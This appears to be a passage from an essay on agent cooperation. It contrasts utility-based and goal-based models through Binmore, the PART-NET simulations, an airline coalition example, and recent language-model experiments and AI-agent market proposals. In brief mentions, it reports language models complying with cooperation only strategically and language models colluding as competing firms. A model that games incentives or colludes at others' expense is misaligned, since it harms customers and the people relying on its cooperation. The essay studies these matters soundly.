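An agent with pro-social motives is self-interested in the sense that it acts on its own goals, but it isn't selfish, because some of those goals concern the welfare of others. People usually feel guilty about letting a friend down because they already care about the friend, so their guilt doesn't show that they help only to avoid it. If they cared only about avoiding guilt, a pill that prevented it would be as good as helping, and few people would accept that substitute.

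Using both methods is harder if rewards weaken people's existing motives. Castelfranchi did not raise this possibility on the panel, though he and Conte later cited harmful effects of incentives on learning and on obedience to norms. The evidence about people is mixed. *Psychological foundations of incentives* warns that changing an incentive may permanently reduce compliance with a rule, even if the change is later reversed. But it also cautions that psychologists' findings on rewards and interest in a task had not yet been shown to matter economically. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, start from the fact that incentives often work well and try to identify when they call for caution. None of this shows that software agents have motives that rewards could weaken.

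Researchers have recently tried both methods on language models. Many use a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone, so each is tempted to let the others pay. Human players contribute more when they can punish one another. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), punishment did not increase cooperation among language models of any size tested. The models included ones with 3 billion and 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so larger models might respond differently.

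Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, added agents programmed to be altruistic, and the other models cooperated more. But after analysing the models' reasoning and testing them in new settings, the researchers concluded that the models were complying strategically and had not adopted a norm of cooperation. The altruism built into some agents had worked as an external incentive for the others.

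Altruism doesn't always help a group, either. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) studies populations that live off a shared resource. In simulations with simple rule-based agents, altruistic populations made the resource last longer when it grew back slowly. When the resource was plentiful, groups of smaller language models often survived longer if the researchers made them selfish, because altruistic groups sometimes harvested too little and starved. Castelfranchi asked for this kind of comparison, and the result depended on the environment and the model.

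### Binmore on saints and conventions

Binmore thought Thatcher and Priestley were both wrong. He argued against Priestley that "a workable society cannot rely on people being saints". People respond to incentives, so only equilibria in what he called the Game of Life can last as social contracts. Thatcher, in his view, overlooked that a society is defined by the equilibrium it has learned to operate through its history.

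The organisers had also asked about the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that societies have properties that nobody can explain by examining their members. Binmore called him "hopelessly wrong" and thought evolutionary psychology had refuted the blank-slate view of the mind, which he attributed to sociologists. He argued that the properties that interested Durkheim are best modelled as conventions for coordinating on one of a society's many equilibria, and that defining an equilibrium requires a theory of individual action.

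This answers the complaint about multiple equilibria fairly well, because a population's history determines which equilibrium it reaches. Colman made a compatible point about the game of heads or tails. Rational players have no basis for choosing a side, but an evolving population with some random variation would settle on one. A population can also settle on a bad equilibrium. If everyone uses the old file format, a program that switches gets 0 instead of 3, and switching is better only once more than a third of its partners use the new format.

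Conte's account of conventions is close to Binmore's, since she too held that a convention benefits agents only if they follow it. But she was also interested in how conventions enter agents' minds. A designer can build a convention into agents as a fixed constraint, but this reduces their autonomy. Autonomous agents would have to understand the convention and decide whether to accept or violate it. This matters most when a convention stops being useful, because agents that merely follow it have no way to consider changing it.

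Binmore and Castelfranchi disagree less about motives than they seem to. Whether an outcome is an equilibrium depends on what the players want. Mutual sending is an equilibrium if each program gives enough weight to the other's payoff, so Binmore's insistence on equilibria doesn't rule out pro-social motives. His remark about saints is about people, whose motives nobody designs, while Castelfranchi was discussing agents that somebody builds.

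A firm that owns every agent in a system can follow Castelfranchi and make them all generous. Binmore's warning is much stronger in an open system, where selfish newcomers can exploit the generous agents, and owners who notice the losses may replace those agents. But incentives have a similar weakness, since somebody has to detect offences and impose the fines. If the enforcers also respond only to incentives, they may take bribes, and somebody has to watch them too. The real dispute is about how long pro-social motives can last under competition and how well incentives can work without them.

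### Markets for today's AI agents

Most recent proposals for governing AI agents are closer to Binmore's view. The fullest plan for a market is *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind. They expect AI agents to form their own economy, closely connected to the human one, unless people deliberately design something else. They worry that a crisis among fast-trading agents could spread, as in the 2010 stock market "flash crash", and suggest partly separate markets, perhaps with their own currency.

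In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, two assistants want to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way, and the other pays it in the agents' currency. The assistant that gave way can then spend this currency on a request that matters more to its user. To make such bargaining fair, Tomašev and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user starts with the same amount of currency, and the agents bid for shared resources such as computing power. The result is fair if no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover money to their own. They acknowledge that equal budgets may not be enough, because a more capable agent may bid more cleverly.

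They also want agents to build reputations, so that a good reputation is worth more than what an agent could gain by deceiving others. This turns the need for reputation that Conte described into an incentive. But they don't rely entirely on incentives, which brings them close to Castelfranchi's position. They write that fair outcomes could come from a process outside the agents or from an intrinsic aversion to inequality, and that different uses may call for different methods.

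*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes markets that reward agents for following set norms, not only for profit or speed, and tax them for harming others. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) takes a more purely economic view: institutions leave preferences alone and change what people gain or lose by acting on them. On this view, a property right makes theft less profitable than trade without making people less greedy. *Institutional AI* (2026), which deals with collusion among language models that act as competing firms, also aims to deter misconduct without assuming that the models will keep following norms on their own.

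*CoopEval* (2026) gives a practical reason for this caution. Making a model more pro-social works only if its user or provider chooses to do so, and they may have reasons not to. The benchmark therefore tests mechanisms that could make cooperation worthwhile for self-interested models. One is a mediator that players can let decide for them. In the file game, the mediator could send both files if both programs delegated, and withhold the file of a program that delegated alone. Delegating would then never leave a program worse off than acting for itself, and if both delegated, each would get 3.

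*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out, however, that incentives erode as participants adapt, so institutions have to change or stop working. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) adds that institutions which make a group of agents more effective do not necessarily direct it to good purposes. Firms that collude, for example, cooperate effectively at their customers' expense.

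## What simulations and combined models show

Researchers can use simulation to compare how agents that choose by net benefit and agents that choose by goals fare in the same society. Conte and Pedone did this in 1998 with a program called PART-NET. In *A simulator for multi-agent partnership formation based on dependence graphs*, Monteiro and Sichman (2005) introduced a successor, PartNET++, which allows partnerships of more than two agents. They described both programs in a chapter of *Multi-Agent-Based Simulation VI* (Sichman and Antunes, 2006).

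### Utilitarians, substantialists and misers

In PART-NET, each agent has several goals of differing importance and several actions of differing cost. An agent needs another agent's action to achieve a goal, so two agents become partners when each can do what the other needs. Conte and Pedone gave every agent one of three strategies. "Utilitarians" look for the largest difference between the importance of a goal and the cost of the action. "Substantialists" pursue the most important goal at any cost, and "misers" look for the lowest cost whatever the goal.

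An example from PartNET++ shows how the strategies differ. An agent has two goals, and needs help from two partners to achieve either.

| | Importance | Cost of help | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal 1** | 1,300 | 90 + 99 | 1,111 |
| **Goal 2** | 1,200 | 43 + 85 | 1,072 |

A utilitarian and a substantialist would both choose goal 1, while a miser would choose goal 2. If help with goal 1 cost 40 more, the utilitarian would switch to goal 2, but the substantialist would not.

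According to the chapter in Sichman and Antunes, thousands of runs of PART-NET supported Conte and Pedone's hypotheses. In mixed societies, utilitarians had the highest net benefit, followed by substantialists and then misers, but substantialists eventually overtook utilitarians in accumulated net benefit. A mixed society also accumulated more than the average of similar societies in which everyone used the same strategy.

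The first two results seem to contradict each other, and Monteiro and Sichman don't explain how to reconcile them. They could both be true if one is about the average gain per exchange and the other is about the total gain over a whole run. For example, a utilitarian that gains 6 from each of ten exchanges would end up with 60, while a substantialist that gains 5 from each of fourteen would end up with 70. The utilitarians would then be choosing better exchanges but falling behind on the total, which is what an economist would want them to maximise.

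It is not very surprising that agents that try to maximise net benefit do well when the experimenter measures net benefit. Conte and Pedone considered maximising utility at most "a modality" of action, a way of pursuing goals and not the reason for acting. David, Sichman and Coelho (1999) concluded from this, in *On being responsible*, that an agent's performance should be measured by the goals it attains. Suppose one agent achieves a single goal worth 10 at a cost of 2, and another achieves three goals worth 6 each at a cost of 4 each. The first agent has the higher net benefit, 8 against 6, but the second attains more goals.

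Counting goals is also a flawed measure, because it would rank a miser that achieved many trivial goals above a substantialist that achieved a few important ones. Another possible measure is the number of partnerships. *Agent-Based Social Simulation with Coalitions in Social Reasoning* (David, Sichman and Coelho, 2001) cites PART-NET as evidence that ranking options by net benefit does not increase the number of coalitions when agents use different strategies. The number of coalitions matters to a designer who wants agents to cooperate often, but an agent gains nothing merely from being in one.

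### Larger partnerships

PartNET++ gives agents plans, so a goal may require several actions by several partners. It also allows exchanges through intermediaries. If A needs something from B but has nothing that B wants, A can help C, and C can repay B. In each step, the agents take turns in random order. On its turn, an agent lists the possible partners for its goals, chooses among them by its strategy, and then looks for a chain of favours that leads back to itself. It insists on having its whole plan completed, but the others may accept help with only part of theirs and wait for the rest.

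In their 2005 abstract, Monteiro and Sichman conclude that "most results" for pairs also hold for larger partnerships. However, the advantage of mixed societies did not clearly hold. This exception is significant because Conte and Pedone had built PART-NET to support a theory about why a society benefits from having different strategies.

The chapter gives figures for one hypothesis, that substantialists do better when they have more goals. Monteiro and Sichman simulated two societies of 60 substantialists a hundred times each. Agents had up to ten goals in the first society and up to five in the second. The average net benefit per partnership was 2,223.7 in the first and 2,071.3 in the second, a difference of about 7%. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the averages varied little from run to run (standard deviations of 46.4 and 50.7).

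But this is weak support for the claim about larger partnerships. To make the results comparable with PART-NET, Monteiro and Sichman allowed only one action per plan and no intermediaries, so the agents were still trading in pairs. The averages are also higher than the stated settings seem to allow, since importance ranged from 0 to 1,000 and two partners should gain at most 2,000 between them. Results for the other hypotheses are in Monteiro (2004), *Simulação de parcerias entre agentes*, the dissertation for which Monteiro developed PartNET++.

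The experiment also does not show that substantialists do better than utilitarians, since it included no utilitarians. Agents with more goals have more to choose from. If importance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, the most important of five goals is worth 833 on average, and the most important of ten is worth 909. Utilitarians would presumably benefit from a wider choice too.

In another chapter of Sichman and Antunes's volume, Moss and Norling warn that turning qualitative information into numbers can make an analysis "more precisely wrong". PART-NET is open to this objection, because it represents an agent's goals by random numbers on the same scale as costs. A critic of utility theory might have expected that some goals can't be compared with costs in this way. Simulations that compare three ways of choosing among these numbers can't test whether numbers can represent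 real goals.

### An airline that needs a partner

David, Sichman and Coelho's 2001 paper uses goals with more content. Its agents are airlines that want to offer routes they can't fly alone. Each knows the others' goals, plans and flights, and none helps another without getting something in return. One airline, Af, wants to offer a route from Paris to Sydney. In the first experiment, it needs two flights operated by Tp and a third operated by Au. Tp accepts its proposal because Af can fly Paris to Moscow, which Tp needs. But Af has nothing that Au wants, so Au refuses and the coalition collapses.

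In the second experiment, new airlines arrive and Af finds a route through London and Hong Kong. Only Ba can fly from London to Hong Kong, but four airlines can fly from Hong Kong to Sydney. The strengths in the table are as printed.

| Airline | Dependence | Strength of its dependence on Af | Its cost for the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ai1** | reciprocal | 17.2 | 113 |
| **Ai2** | reciprocal | 0.5 | 113 |
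| **Ba** | one-sided | 4.1 | 113 |
| **Tw** | one-sided | 95.4 | 103 |

Strength is meant to rise with the importance of the goals that Af could help with, and to fall with the cost of helping. Af compares the kind of dependence first, and uses strength only to break a tie and cost only if the tie remains. It therefore chooses Ai1, although it would choose Tw if it compared strength or cost first, because Tw has the higher strength and can fly the route more cheaply. Some of the printed strengths do not follow from the paper's formula and data, so the finding that Tw has the higher strength depends on taking them as given.

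The label "one-sided" is misleading here because it means that Tw does not need Af according to Af's plans. According to Tw's own plans, it needs Af's flights to reach Algiers, Marseille and Dakar, so Af could offer Tw a swap, as it successfully did with Tp. The actual difference is that Af agrees with Ai1, but not with Tw, about how to achieve the partner's goal.

In return for the Sydney flight, Af offers to fly Paris to New York, because both airlines regard that flight as part of the right way to get from Rome to Boston. The flight would cost Af 102, while nothing that Tw needs would cost it more than 22. If importance and cost are on the same scale, a utility maximiser could work out whether the agreement is worth the extra 80. Sydney is worth 120 to Af, so the probability of success would have to be at least two-thirds (67 percentage points) higher for a coalition with Ai1 than for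 one with Tw. Af also wants to offer Rome to Boston, which is worth 40 to it. Even if the New York flight made that goal certain, the difference in probability would have to be at least a third.

A maximiser might not pursue Sydney at all, because the whole route has an estimated cost of 276.5 and an importance of 120, while Paris to Dublin has an estimated cost of 12 and an importance of 116. Af pursues its most important feasible goal, like the student committed to a thesis. This is harder to defend in an airline, which might never open the profitable route. David and colleagues set aside how an agent chooses among its own goals and concentrated on how it chooses partners.

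David and colleagues admitted that their experiments gave "no clue" whether a better kind of dependence should outweigh a greater strength. They suggested that partners who share a goal may trust each other more, but noticed that shared goals also tended to leave an agent with fewer possible proposals. Having fewer proposals makes the search easier but may exclude a better deal. David and colleagues hoped that an agent could learn to adjust its order of priorities to the complexity of the search. The order would then depend on its expected results, which is close to what a utility theorist would recommend.

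Rodrigues and Luck, writing in Sichman and Antunes's volume, also point out that an agent has to keep updating its dependence network as needs and abilities change, or the network becomes inaccurate. They propose that agents instead keep accounts of favours given and received, an idea they take from the psychologist Jean Piaget. An agent that helped another would then have a claim on it later, even if both agents' needs had since changed.

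### Putting goals and utility together

Other researchers have tried to combine the two approaches in agents' decision rules. In 1997, Nicholas Jennings and J. Campos proposed that a socially responsible agent may perform any action whose joint benefit is greater than its joint loss. In the original file game, each file sent brings a joint gain of 3, so both programs may send.

David and colleagues objected in 1999 that this rule adds up agents' utilities without taking their goals into account. An agent in a large open network may be able to tell which goals its actions would help others achieve, but it is much less likely to know their utility functions. David and colleagues proposed five principles instead. For example, an agent may adopt the goal of another agent it depends on, and it may adopt a goal that one of its own actions would achieve. A responsible agent follows as many of the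 principles as its resources allow.

These principles need less information than Jennings and Campos's rule, which they were meant to replace, but they also give agents less guidance. They permit an agent to spend 100 units of effort to save another agent 1 unit, which the rule does not. David and colleagues provisionally assumed that the agents' goals never conflict, so their principles, unlike a utility function, offer no way to choose between an agent's own goal and another agent's.

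In *Cooperation and Group Utility* (2000), Guido Boella, Rossana Damiano and Leonardo Lesmo describe an agent that adopts a partner's goal only if this would increase their group's utility. To decide, the agent predicts what the partner would do if it adopted the goal. For example, a robot might use 2 units of effort to fetch a tool if its partner would otherwise waste 5, but not if the partner was about to fetch the tool anyway. The agent still reasons about adopting goals, but it does so by calculating utility. Its concern for the group comes from the designer, who chose whose utility to count.

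Mehdi Dastani and Leendert van der Torre took the opposite approach in *What Is a Joint Goal?* (2002). Their agents have rules for what to believe and desire in given circumstances, with no probabilities or numerical utilities. They proved that a group of such agents acts as if it were maximising the joint goals it achieves, although no agent in it calculates a maximum. An observer can describe a single agent with consistent preferences as a maximiser in the same way.

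In *Endogenous Games with Goals* (2016), Paolo Turrini models players who have goals as well as payoffs. Before the game starts, they can promise each other payments that depend on what the other does. Suppose each program in the file game promises to pay the other 3 for sending its file. If the other program sends, a program gets 3 − 3 + 3 = 3 by sending and 5 − 3 = 2 by withholding. If the other withholds, it gets −2 + 3 = 1 by sending and 0 by withholding. Both programs therefore send. But if one of them has a goal of keeping its file secret, and this goal takes priority over any payoff, no payment will make it send.

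Turrini's model therefore allows goals that are not interchangeable, while still analysing the players' choices by looking for equilibria. Boella and his co-authors keep goal adoption but make it depend on utility. Both models include goals, but this only partly answers the complaint that economic agents have no place for them, since a designer still has to specify the goals and their priority. Both also assume that the available actions are given or easy to generate, so they explain little about how an agent searches for options, where the critique was strongest.

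### Agents that ask what is appropriate

Language models make it possible to build agents that neither maximise utility nor follow a fixed ranking of goals. An early example is Concordia, a program for social simulations that Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in 2023. A typical Concordia agent uses a language model and a store of memories to answer three questions: what kind of situation it is in, what kind of person it is, and what such a person would do in such a situation. It then describes its intended action in ordinary language, and another model, the "game master", determines what happens as a result.

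An agent of this kind might send its file because colleagues normally share files, without comparing payoffs or working out whom it depends on. This departs further from economics than Castelfranchi and Conte did, since their agents still look for means to their goals. The agent's motives are also harder to inspect, because they are spread across its memories and the language model's training.

Concordia later became the basis of a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, in which entrants' agents had to negotiate and solve problems of collective action with unfamiliar partners. Chandler Smith and colleagues reported in 2025 that the agents had large gaps in their ability to cooperate reliably, particularly when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. The agents did not need utility functions to take part, but the organisers still scored them by their gains.
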